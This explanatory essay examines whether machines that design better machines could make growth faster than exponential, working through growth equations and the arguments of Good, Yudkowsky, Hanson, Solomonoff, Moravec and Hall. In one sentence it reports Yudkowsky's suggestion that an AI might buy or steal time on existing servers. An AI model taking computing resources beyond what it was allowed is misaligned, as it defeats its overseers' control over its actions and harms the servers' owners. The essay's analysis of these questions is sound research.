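# Whether computers that design better computers could make growth faster than exponential

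## Growth curves, uploads and what is being asked

Engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Since the early 1960s, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists have disagreed about where this leads once machines can do most or all of the design work themselves. The question is whether growth must eventually outrun every exponential, or whether it is limited by the size of the human workforce, compared with which one machine mind is tiny, and the cost of building and running many such minds. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, like money at fixed interest, so its doubling time never changes. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

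Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the process in which machines help to design better machines, which then help to design the next. The term does not imply any particular speed. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works through the mathematics, uses it even when people still do almost all the work or when the gains soon dwindle.

### Good's claim

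The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

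Good did not specify a growth curve when he used the word "explosion". He had told a version of the story three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers first build a machine with no more mental potential than a small lizard. They then spend many times as much on one that matches a human baby, and slightly more than that on one that matches a baby Newton. They teach this last machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. A note to that essay defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Growth at a steady percentage rate would meet that definition if it were fast enough. Some later writers use a much stricter definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors, reserves "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities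 that go to infinity in finite time.

Good also addressed an economic objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good conceded that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that at double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent. His reply depends on that guess, for which he offered no evidence. If the step from ordinary to ultraintelligent multiplied the cost by ten thousand, Bowden's objection would keep much of its force.

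The inference made with the word "unquestionably" has a larger gap. If every machine can design a better one, then each successor is better, but we can't infer how much better or how soon. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and so on. The machines would keep improving for ever, but none would be more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

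In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, called the missing premise the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability a machine gains by using its ability to improve itself. He described three possibilities. Returns might be so low that each further step needs exponentially more effort, and self-improvement peters out. They might resemble those of the existing world economy, where a single AI would add little to the work of seven billion people, so growth would speed up only gradually as machines got cheaper. Or they might be far higher than anything in human history, because people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains.

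Yudkowsky also quotes a candidate for the premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, the "proportionality thesis", which says that a given increase in the designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. This alone does not make growth faster than exponential. If each machine designs a successor that is better by the same proportion, and each design takes a year, growth is exponential. For growth to be faster, the proportion must rise or better machines must finish the next design sooner. Cunningham and colleagues make a related criticism of Good's sentence. They argue that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input that grows slowly and that other inputs cannot replace.

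### The shapes of growth

One equation holds most of the shapes in dispute:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, t is time in years and dx/dt is the amount x gains per year. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly the current size of x affects its growth. Economists would call p an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. With p = 0.5, doubling x multiplies the yearly gain by only about 1.4. With p = 1 the gain doubles, and with p = 2 it quadruples.

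Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1). This rate falls as x grows when p is below 1, stays constant when p equals 1, and rises when p is above 1. The following table uses k = 0.35 a year and an initial x of 1, so all four curves start at the same growth rate and differ only in p.

| p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | x after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
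| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 3.3 years | 4.7 years | about 7.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | about 33 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | infinite after about 5.7 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years | infinite after about 2.9 years |

Growth becomes infinite in a finite time when the doubling times add up to a finite total. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the endless sum 1.43 + 0.71 + 0.36 + … never exceeds 2.86 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into less than three years. For any p above 1, growth becomes infinite 1/((p−1)·k) years from the start. This may take much longer if p is only slightly above 1. With p = 1.1, it takes almost 29 years.

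The curves are hard to tell apart early on. After one year x is 1.38 with p = 0.5 and 1.54 with p = 2, a difference that a noisy measurement could easily miss. Ord makes this point about AI, where tiny differences near the borderline decide the long-run behaviour but measurements of intelligence are rough. Also, p may not stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to change as progress runs into new limits, so a process can accelerate for a while, in what they call a growth spurt, and then stop accelerating. The equation also leaves out curves that grow faster than every exponential without ever reaching infinity. These become important once each round of improvement takes a minimum time.

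### What an infinite curve can describe

Mathematicians call the date at which such a curve would reach infinity a finite-time singularity. Computers and economies will not become infinite, so any model with p above 1 must fail before that date, though it can still describe earlier growth well. If p = 2 and a physical limit stops growth once x has multiplied a thousandfold, the real process could follow the curve through almost ten doublings and leave it only about one day before the singularity. Ord compares the curve to an exponential, which often fits the start of a process that later levels off. He adds that physicists treat a singularity as a sign that the model breaks down there and something unmodelled takes over.

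World population is the best-known case. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of population covering nearly two thousand years. Their equation has the form given above, and the best fit makes p about 2, as Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The precise date was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

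The curve nonetheless fit well for decades after the paper appeared. Willms notes that in 1994, roughly halfway to the date, population was running slightly ahead of it. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula held until the 1990s. By 2016 it required a doubling time of five years, and by the end of 2025, six months. The curve described about two millennia of real growth despite its absurd endpoint, and it failed about thirty years before its singularity. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, connect that curve to current models of AI research, which use the same kind of equation, and they also don't treat the dates they calculate as forecasts. Evidence that p exceeds 1 today would support a claim about acceleration now, but how far the growth goes depends on limits that the equation does not include.

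### A faster pace is not acceleration

People often mistake a large, one-time speed-up for faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose machines take over all research and do it ten times as quickly. In the equation, k rises from 0.35 to 3.5 and p stays the same. With p = 1, the doubling time drops from two years to about ten weeks and stays there. The growth rate climbs during the transition, and an observer who saw only those years would record shrinking doubling times, but the climb ends once machines have taken over all the research.

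The first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, illustrates how growth can be much faster and still be exponential. In Yudkowsky's account, the neutron count doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the pile down. Atoms release most of their neutrons at the instant they split and a small share later. If the pile had been able to sustain itself without the later neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times faster.

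Ord observes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of ordinary AI progress into each year and bring many of the dangers of an explosion, even though the shape of the growth curve would be unchanged.

### Uploads, digital workers and compute

Much of the debate uses the example of an upload, or brain emulation, which is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the person did. Nobody has made one. Good considered something close to it when he guessed that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars a neuron, though he had no particular person's brain in mind. Uploads are useful in theory because nobody has to specify how intelligent they are. An upload of a good chip designer would be as good at designing chips as the original person, so the remaining questions are how many copies people can afford to run and at what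 speed.

A "digital worker" is any software, whether an upload or an AI system, that does the work of one person. The number of digital workers is the available compute (the amount of computation, or the chips that supply it) divided by what each one uses. If better programs halve the computation that an upload needs, the same chips can run twice as many uploads, or the same number at twice the speed, but none of them is any cleverer than before. Ord remarks that several recent models of an "intelligence explosion" have exactly this form. They describe rising efficiency, which leads to an explosion in the supply of labour rather than in intelligence.

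### Efficiency, ability and output

The letter x stands for several quantities that writers easily confuse. One is the efficiency of computers, which is how much a given amount of hardware, energy or money can accomplish. It depends on both the chips and the programs. Cunningham and colleagues measure the efficiency of programs by how little computation it takes to train a system to a fixed level of ability. By one such measure, the computation needed to train a system to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Another quantity is the ability of AI systems, which is what they can do at all. A third is the output of the economy, which is the value of the goods and services that people and machines produce.

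Ability is the hardest of these to put on a growth curve, because it has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual rating of players. Ord points out that the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. An ability score can even go to infinity. If a machine's error rate on some set of tasks falls to zero, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but this only means that it now does those tasks perfectly, and it may still be poor at others.

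Accelerating gains in efficiency therefore need not produce accelerating gains in ability. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case with a hard ceiling, in which training becomes more efficient at a rising rate while the abilities of the trained systems level off. Ability at one task also need not carry over to economic output. To sustain the research loop, machines need only be good at finding better algorithms, a task on which a computer can readily check its own results. Most of the economy needs broader skills, for which good training data may be scarce, and those skills can lag while the loop speeds up.

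Growth could also speed up without any increase in intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which anyone who buys a computer can run an upload on it as a skilled worker, and he concluded that such an economy might double in months. Output surges because workers can be manufactured. As Yudkowsky stresses, the model contains no mind more intelligent than the people already alive.

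## The argument that faster computers would design faster computers ever sooner

The simplest argument for runaway growth requires only faster minds, not cleverer ones. Yudkowsky gave it in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Researchers were doubling the speed of computers about every two years, while their own brains stayed the same speed. Suppose that computers equal to those researchers take over the work. They double computer speed in two years, then move onto the new machines and think twice as fast. The next doubling needs the same amount of thinking, so it takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so speed would become infinite four years after the start.

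Chalmers (2010) calls this process a speed explosion and considers it logically independent of an intelligence explosion. An uploaded human mind running at a thousand times human speed would do a year's work in under nine hours without being any more intelligent.

The series is a case of the growth equation with p = 2. If x is computer speed, starting at 1, then

dx/dt = k·x², with k = 1/4 a year

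has the solution x = 1/(1 − t/4). Speed reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, and it becomes infinite at four, exactly as in the series. One factor of x appears because a given amount of thinking raises speed by a given percentage. The other appears because researchers on faster machines get through x times as much thinking in a year. In this story they wait for each doubling to finish before they upgrade. If they upgraded continuously, k would be about 0.35, as in the earlier table, and infinity would arrive after 2.9 years.

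### Buying researchers instead of speeding them up

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had reached infinity by another route eleven years before. Ray Solomonoff had spent his career on getting machines to reason from evidence. In his version each machine researcher thinks no faster than before, but falling prices let a fixed budget buy more of them:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

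Here c is the size of the community of computer scientists, both people and machines, with the human community counting as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, and R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. In the first equation, the community grows each year by the amount of computing power that year's spending buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing halves every four years with human researchers alone, which makes A about 0.17 per year. Once machines have doubled the community, the price halves every two years.

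If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c would then become infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it would take eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

When machines far outnumber people, c grows with p = 2 and x with p = 1.5. The exponent for x is lower than in Yudkowsky's series because a faster chip speeds up every researcher who gets one, while a cheaper chip enlarges the community only as money is spent.

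Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985 and would cost a thousandth of that forty years later. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then cost a hundred million dollars. With ten million dollars a year spent after that, his equations reach infinity in eleven years. He did not believe in the infinity and instead expected the computer science community to grow a hundredfold in that time. He identified the continued fall in price as the weak point. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and for those still undiscovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) adds that time in these equations starts only when machines reach nearly human ability,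 so the equations cannot predict when that will happen.

### What the series takes for granted

Yudkowsky's version rests on four premises, and any of them could fail while the others held:

- Machines do all of the research. If people had to do a tenth of the work at their own pace, no doubling could take less than about ten weeks, and growth would settle into a fast exponential.
- Progress is proportional to the thinking done, so researchers who think twice as fast finish in half the time. The series can survive a weaker link than this. If each doubling of speed cut the time for the next doubling by only a fifth, the total would be ten years.
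- Each doubling takes as much thinking as the last. If each took twice as much, every doubling would last two years and growth would be an ordinary exponential.
- Nothing takes a fixed amount of calendar time. If factories needed a month to turn each design into chips, no doubling could be quicker than a month.

Some readers doubted from the start that each doubling would be only as difficult as the last. Leitl (1996), replying to Yudkowsky on a mailing list that November, denied that computing power was still doubling every two years. He thought the industry was already in its "saturation zone", with memory bandwidth hardly rising. Computing power went on doubling well past 1996, but a later slowdown of the same kind would damage the argument just as much.

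### Hanson's objections of 1998

In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) called Yudkowsky's essay the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and loosely the power of computers, doubles about every two years. Hanson could not tell whether the thinking of all humanity or only that of computer designers was supposed to drive this doubling.

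If all of humanity contributes to improving computers, the rate of improvement should have risen with population. Yet for a long time humanity grew greatly while computing hardware did not improve at all. Hanson added that humanity had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computing power (his sentence omits the "not" that this meaning requires). If the rate had risen with population, a doubling time of two years in 1998 would imply one of six years in 1930. But computing power had doubled roughly every two years for half a century, according to Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), even though population had grown substantially over that period.

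This objection is sound, and Yudkowsky left himself open to it by comparing the computing power of all human brains with that of all machines. But the series depends only on faster designers of computers replacing slower ones, and the growing number of farmers in 1700 is no evidence about that. Hanson made a better point when he doubted that putting many people into computer research in 1700 would have helped much. Better computers require more than thinking about computers, and those researchers would have lacked the materials, machines and physics that other fields later supplied.

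On the narrower reading, doubling times should have shrunk as the number of computer researchers grew. Hanson believed they had not, and he asked whether anyone had figures. His own paper allows a rough test, because it puts the doubling time of scientific progress at about fifteen years. If the number of computer researchers grew at that pace, it rose tenfold in fifty years. The doubling time of computing power should then have dropped from two years to about ten weeks, but it stayed near two years. This test uses the growth of science in place of a count of chip researchers, which economists made later, but the discrepancy is too large to depend on the exact figure. The premises of proportional progress and equal difficulty therefore cannot both be right.

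Allowing for the rising difficulty of doublings changes the conclusion surprisingly little. If extra researchers were fully productive, each doubling must have taken about 10 per cent more work than the one before, because the doubling time stayed at two years while research effort doubled every fifteen. If researchers think twice as fast at each stage but have 10 per cent more work to do, the stages last 2 years, 1.1 years, 0.6 years and so on, and the total is about 4.4 years instead of four. For growth to stay exponential, each doubling would have to take twice as much work as the last. Had that been true over the 25 doublings of that half-century, the number of researchers would have had to multiply by about 33 million to keep the doubling time at two years.

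Extra researchers may mostly duplicate one another's work. If so, we can learn little from the record about researchers who are faster but no more numerous. Yudkowsky later insisted on this distinction, arguing that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

Hanson showed that the argument's premises were false as stated, but on his own figures the correction is too small to prevent an explosion. However, the calculation assumes that thinking was the scarce input throughout. If the industry's progress also depended on experiments and factories, which grew alongside the workforce and which faster thinking would not replace, the series fails for a reason that counting researchers would not reveal.

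Yudkowsky (1998) replied within three hours that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument in favor of it". He conceded that it was unjustified to assume that a fixed doubling time would continue forever, or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He defended a more general claim, that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. That is true, but it is equally true of money at fixed interest and of every other curve with a p above zero, including those that slow down.

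### The exchange over "recursion"

*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond paying $500 a year. If he spends the interest, his total earnings rise in a straight line, slightly more steeply than before. If he keeps reinvesting the interest, they begin to grow exponentially. Feeding the output of a process back into it changes the form of the equation that describes its growth, not just a number in it.

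Yudkowsky compared chip engineers who merely use computers to the man with one bond. He guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could not copy the technology, the doubling time would change by only a month or so. If the engineers were instead uploads running on their own chips, chips from six doublings ahead would let them do everything 64 times as fast, including designing the next chip.

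His mathematics is short. Let s be computer speed and let R be the curve that relates speed to research time, so that in our world s = R(t). For human researchers, a year of thinking and a year of the calendar are the same thing, so past data cannot show which of them R really depends on. Yudkowsky thought the cause was obviously the thinking and not the motion of the planets. If y is the total thinking time so far, then s = R(y). Researchers who run on the chips accumulate thinking time at the rate dy/dt = s, so

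dy/dt = R(y).

If R is exponential, y becomes infinite at a finite date. Stalls in progress also pass quickly. A problem that would delay human engineers by ten years would delay uploads running at a thousand times human speed by less than four days.

Hanson replied in the comments that the word "recursion" was ambiguous. It could mean accelerating growth, but nobody had yet shown that sped-up researchers would produce that. It could also mean a loop in which each factor promotes the next, though many such loops do not accelerate. If it meant adding one more power to the growth equation, he wrote, "it is an open question what sorts of AIs would do that". He also objected that the model left out the usual elements of even the simplest theories of economic growth.

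Yudkowsky did not recognise his own idea in Hanson's phrase about one more power, but the phrase is exactly right for computer speed. With human researchers, Moore's law is dx/dt = k·x, where x is computer speed. Researchers who run on the chips do x times as much work per calendar year, so the equation becomes dx/dt = k·x². The same step adds one power of x to any other growth equation. If human researchers would have improved speed by a constant amount each year, uploads would improve it exponentially. If progress under human researchers would have levelled off completely, progress under uploads would also level off, but sooner.

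The algebra is therefore not in dispute. Hanson asked for evidence that real research would gain the whole extra power. Yudkowsky assumed in his example that it would, by supposing that robots, sensors, factories and the market for chips all speed up along with the engineers. He said this was not a realistic picture of the future, and he agreed with Hanson that most self-improving programs would fizzle out.

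A former Intel employee disputed the guess about the sealed boxes. He estimated that with computers from ten years ahead, a chip's design cycle would run hundreds of times faster, though much of the physical experimentation behind new manufacturing processes would not. Design cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex, which used up the extra computing power. This is one person's recollection, but if he was right, computers had been speeding up their own design for decades while growth remained exponential. That supports Hanson's view that a loop can be strong without accelerating.

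### How little improvement is enough

Speed does not have to double at every stage for the series to have a finite sum. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked this out in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), his notes on the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularized the word "singularity". Moravec first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. A better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs and a better circuit might double what fits on a chip, together giving a factor of four. He found this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he weakened it, speed still tended to become infinite in a finite time.

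Assume that each stage of the research takes the same amount of thinking and that the first lasts two years. If the machines of successive stages have speeds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the stages last 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, and the whole infinite series takes about 3.3 years. The total is finite even though the percentage improvements shrink. The tenth machine is only 23 per cent faster than the ninth, and the hundredth is 2 per cent faster than the ninety-ninth. If the speeds are instead 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total time has no limit and growth is only exponential.

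The border between these cases depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of doublings of speed that one doubling of all the thinking done so far yields. When researchers run on their own chips, and thinking is all they need, the growth equation has

p = 2 − 1/r.

When r is 1, p is 1 and growth is exponential. When r is 2, as in Moravec's series of squares, p is 1.5. Yudkowsky's series is the extreme case in which r rises without limit and p is 2, so he assumed far more than faster-than-exponential growth requires. Hanson's figures of fifteen years for science and two years for computing would put r at about 7.5.

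In 1999 Moravec could not solve the cases between r = 1 and r = 2. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) showed that these reach infinity in finite time too. He also found a curve that grows faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. If dx/dt = x·(1 + ln x), the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of x, and that logarithm grows exponentially. If the term in brackets is squared, x again reaches infinity in finite time.

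This robustness is less impressive than it seems because, as Sandberg remarks, almost any gain from scale will create a singularity on paper. The important question is whether a model that matches reality has one. Hanson (1999) made much the same point about Moravec's notes, arguing that one can write down many equations, "some of which have singularities, and some of which don't", and should trust those that have explained past growth. He expected diminishing returns to any single input, but possibly increasing returns to all of them together. For example, if doubling either of two inputs multiplies progress by 1.5, then doubling both multiplies it by about 2.3. Faster researchers might therefore achieve little on their own, but might set off explosive growth if laboratories and factories increased in proportion.

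Moravec also dropped the assumption that machines do all the research. In what he considered his most realistic version, people keep working at a steady pace and machines add to their output in proportion to computer speed. For a long time the result is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, then ten years before the model's computer speed becomes infinite, machines contribute about 3 per cent as much research as people do, and the doubling time is about three weeks shorter than two years. Machines match people's contribution two years before speed becomes infinite.

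## How much one uploaded mind adds to the work of humans

Moravec's mixture of people and machines can begin with a single upload that thinks at human speed, the smallest possible machine contribution. A common objection to the intelligence explosion is that one such mind would add little to the work of so many humans. Yudkowsky rejects this objection and attributed it roughly to Hanson, but Hanson had not confirmed the attribution.

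The objection predates Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson's collection of comments from thirteen people, the philosopher Max More argued that one superintelligence, or even a few, would hardly speed up technology, because people can match a fast thinker by dividing the work among many. He expected that millions of such minds working together would improve technology quickly, but without a sudden break.

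### One more researcher

Suppose that N people double computer speed every two years, and that progress is proportional to the number of minds at work. With one upload added, the doubling takes

2 / (1 + 1/N) years.

If N is 30,000, the upload shortens the two years by about 35 minutes. If N is 8.2 billion, roughly the world's population, it shortens them by about 8 milliseconds.

The figure of 30,000 comes from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall's essay *Singularity, part 3* (Foresight Institute, 2009), which draws on a paper he gave at AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He estimated that 1 per cent of Americans are scientists or engineers and that 1 per cent of those work in fields related to cognitive science. He thought perhaps ten times as many people improve computer hardware and software in general. With 300,000 researchers, the upload would save three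 and a half minutes.

Almost none of the world's 8.2 billion people design computers. The rest grow food, mine copper, run power stations and buy the phones whose sales pay for the next chips. Progress would stop without all of them, but the objection concerns the effect of adding one more mind, which depends on that mind's job. One more chip designer speeds up chip design far more than one more farmer, who adds almost nothing to it. An uploaded chip designer would do design work, so it makes sense to compare it with other chip designers.

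The rest of humanity still matters, because the arrival of an upload does not multiply the materials, machines and customers that people supply. Hanson doubted in 1998 that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve the doubling time. If 1 per cent more researchers bring only half a per cent more progress, the upload saves about 17 minutes instead of 35, which is still more than 100,000 times 8 milliseconds. Counting all of humanity as researchers therefore greatly understates the upload's first contribution.

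### How long a small start delays the acceleration

On any of these figures, one upload at human speed is negligible. But it need not stay at human speed. If it moves onto each new generation of computers, then after k doublings it thinks 2^k times as fast as a person and does the work of 2^k researchers. The next doubling takes

2 / (1 + 2^k/N) years.

The following table shows what happens among 30,000 researchers.

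| Doublings completed | Upload's speed (person = 1) | Years since the start | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 years less 35 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 10.0 | 2 years less 19 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19.9 | 2 years less 24 days |
| 15 | 32,768 | 28.4 | 11 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 30.6 | 20 days |

This infinite series of doublings takes about 31 years in total, or about 67 years if N is 8.2 billion. Both totals are very close to 2·log₂N + 1 years. Each doubling takes nearly two years until the upload does as much work as everyone else combined, which happens after about log₂N doublings, and the remaining doublings pass quickly. Doubling N therefore adds only two years to the total. The world's population is about 270,000 times Hall's 30,000, or 18 doublings, so the total is 36 years longer.

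In this model, a small initial contribution from the upload delays the acceleration but does not prevent it. In the growth equation, human researchers contribute a term with p = 1 and the upload contributes a term with p = 2, which eventually overtakes the first term however small it is at the start.

For most of the wait, though, the upload's effect is too small to notice in measurements of the doubling time. After twenty years it has brought progress forward by only 25 days. Human researchers also have to keep doubling computer speed every two years until the upload is fast enough to matter. That takes about 15 doublings if there are 30,000 researchers, making computers about 30,000 times as fast, and 33 doublings if there are 8.2 billion, making them about 8 billion times as fast. If chips reached a physical limit before then, the acceleration would never begin.

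For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time (the time needed to go once round the loop) must also shrink rapidly towards zero, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows. If no new computer could be ready in less than a month, then after about 30 years growth among 30,000 researchers would settle at one doubling a month, which is still 24 times as fast as before.

### Hall's case for trade

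Hall doubted that a lone AI would gain anything by working on itself. He assumed that 30,000 people together improve AI at about the pace of Moore's law, so each person contributes an improvement of 0.002 per cent a year. A human-level AI working only on itself would improve by the same amount. Over that year, by Hall's figures, the hardware that a given sum buys would improve by at least 60 per cent. He concluded that the AI "would be much, much better off hiring itself out as an accountant" and spending its salary on new hardware.

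Hall applied the same reasoning to an AI with a talent for hardware, which should sell its designs and buy its software from others. Only an AI whose own research could match Moore's law would have reason to stop trading. But once AIs are cheaper than the people they replace, they will also work for chip companies such as Intel, and the whole industry will speed up along with the AI. Hall found that this holds even if the AI reinvests everything it has and even if 300 researchers are enough to sustain Moore's law.

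This is a good argument against the idea that a single machine could improve in isolation until it outpaced everyone else, but not against acceleration. In Hall's account, the lone AI falls behind because the industry's research gets faster and faster as AIs join it.

Hall's comparison also changes once the AI has copies. An improvement of 0.002 per cent makes almost no difference to one AI, but if 50,000 copies share it, together they gain the output of one extra worker and keep that gain in later years. The gain then makes up for a year of research within a year. Chip companies employ designers for much the same reason, since one good design goes into millions of chips.

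In Hanson's model of an economy with machine intelligence, as Sandberg summarises it, wages fall along with the price of the computers that can replace workers. An AI that could do accounts for the price of its hardware would compete with every other AI that could do the same, so it would soon have little left to invest.

### Thirty thousand copies

Hall then considered a case he called fanciful, in which the 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do their work, start 30,000 copies of it and resign. The money that paid their salaries now rents servers for the copies. Because computing gets cheaper at the pace of Moore's law, the same money pays for more AIs each year. Hall also assumed that the AIs' research would improve the efficiency of their own programs at about the same pace. He calculated that the 30,000 copies would grow to the equivalent of about 5 billion people in a decade.

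Hall's result follows if hardware and software each improve at a continuously compounded rate of 0.6 a year (30,000 times 0.00002), or 1.2 a year together. The workforce then multiplies by e^1.2, or about 3.3, each year. After ten years it is about 163,000 times as large, or 4.9 billion. Hall described this as growth of about 300 per cent a year, but multiplying by 3.3 is a rise of about 230 per cent. Growth of 300 per cent a year would lead to 31 billion.

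The pace Hall chose for Moore's law affects his result far more than this slip does. His continuous rate of 0.6 a year means a doubling every 14 months. If hardware and software each doubled every two years instead, the 30,000 would become 31 million after a decade, less than 1 per cent of his figure.

Hall presented his growth rate as an upper bound on self-improvement. It isn't one on his own assumptions. By the end of the decade the AIs are doing more than 160,000 times as much research as at the start, yet their programs still improve by the same percentage each year. If every researcher contributes 0.00002 a year, twice as many researchers should improve the programs twice as fast. With hardware left on its old course, the equation becomes

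dx/dt = 0.6·x + 0.6·x²

where x is the workforce as a multiple of the original 30,000. It becomes infinite after about 14 months.

The workforce quadruples every 14 months because hardware and software both double, so the rate would stay constant only if each doubling of the programs' efficiency took four times as much work as the one before. Hall offered no evidence that it would, but he did give reasons to expect slower growth than he had calculated. Most technologies improve exponentially at first and then level off. Researchers have to search and experiment to find new approaches. Processors, memory, disks and communications improve at different rates, and the slowest holds back the others. Any of these could keep growth below his bound, but whether they do depends on how research and engineering progress, which can't be worked out from the number of copies.

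Yudkowsky replied under the essay two days later, mainly with links to his debate with Hanson. One of the linked posts, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, describes a bondholder whose wealth never grows faster than exponentially because he reinvests at a fixed interest rate. Hall's AIs resemble this bondholder. Yudkowsky thought that researchers who improve themselves raise the rate.

Forethought's later *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models what happens after AI has taken over AI research, which is also where Hall's case begins. In the model, the amount of thinking devoted to research rises in proportion to the quality of the software, while the compute for experiments stays fixed. Progress may then accelerate or slow down, depending on the returns to research.

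### Copying, speed and the choice of minds

A single upload would add little to a group of 30,000 or 8.2 billion people, but whoever had one could make more. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists copying among the ways digital minds might outdo people, along with higher speed, better communication and the transfer of skills between minds. Solomonoff had noticed the economic side of copying in 1985. Training the first machine may be very expensive, but as Sandberg notes, the copies come already trained. A new human researcher, by contrast, needs two decades of upbringing and education.

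The number of copies can grow with the supply of chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that production of AI chips roughly doubles every year. If that continued, and there were enough chips to run 270 million AIs in one year, there could be enough to run about 540 million in the next.

Growth in the number of copies greatly shortens the wait. Suppose there is one upload at the start, the number of copies doubles every year, and all of them move continuously onto faster computers. Among 30,000 researchers, computer speed becomes infinite after about 11 years, compared with 30 for a single upload that upgrades in the same way. Among 8.2 billion people, it takes about 23 years instead of 66. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might not have to wait for new chips, because it could buy or steal time on existing servers.

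An upload that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person has an advantage over a thousand researchers who work side by side. The researchers must divide a problem, explain their results to one another and wait for each other to finish, while the upload does the same amount of work in sequence and remembers all of it. This helps most with long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last and none has to wait for anything in the outside world.

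Hall set the productivity of his AI at one human equivalent, but a company would copy the best researcher it could find, and every copy would be as good as the original. If the best chip designer accomplishes as much as a hundred average ones, a single upload of that designer cuts the wait in a field of 30,000 researchers from 31 years to about 17.

Owners can also assign copies to whatever work they choose. On Hall's figures, only one American in ten thousand worked in fields related to cognitive science. Assigning 30,000 digital workers to those fields would double their workforce while adding less than a thousandth of 1 per cent to the number of minds in the world. The best answer to the claim that a few machine minds cannot matter among billions of people is that they would only have to outnumber the people who do the same research.

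### Why copies may count for less than people

These replies treat 30,000 copies of one mind as 30,000 different researchers. Copies that start with the same knowledge and receive the same problem will tend to try the same solution.

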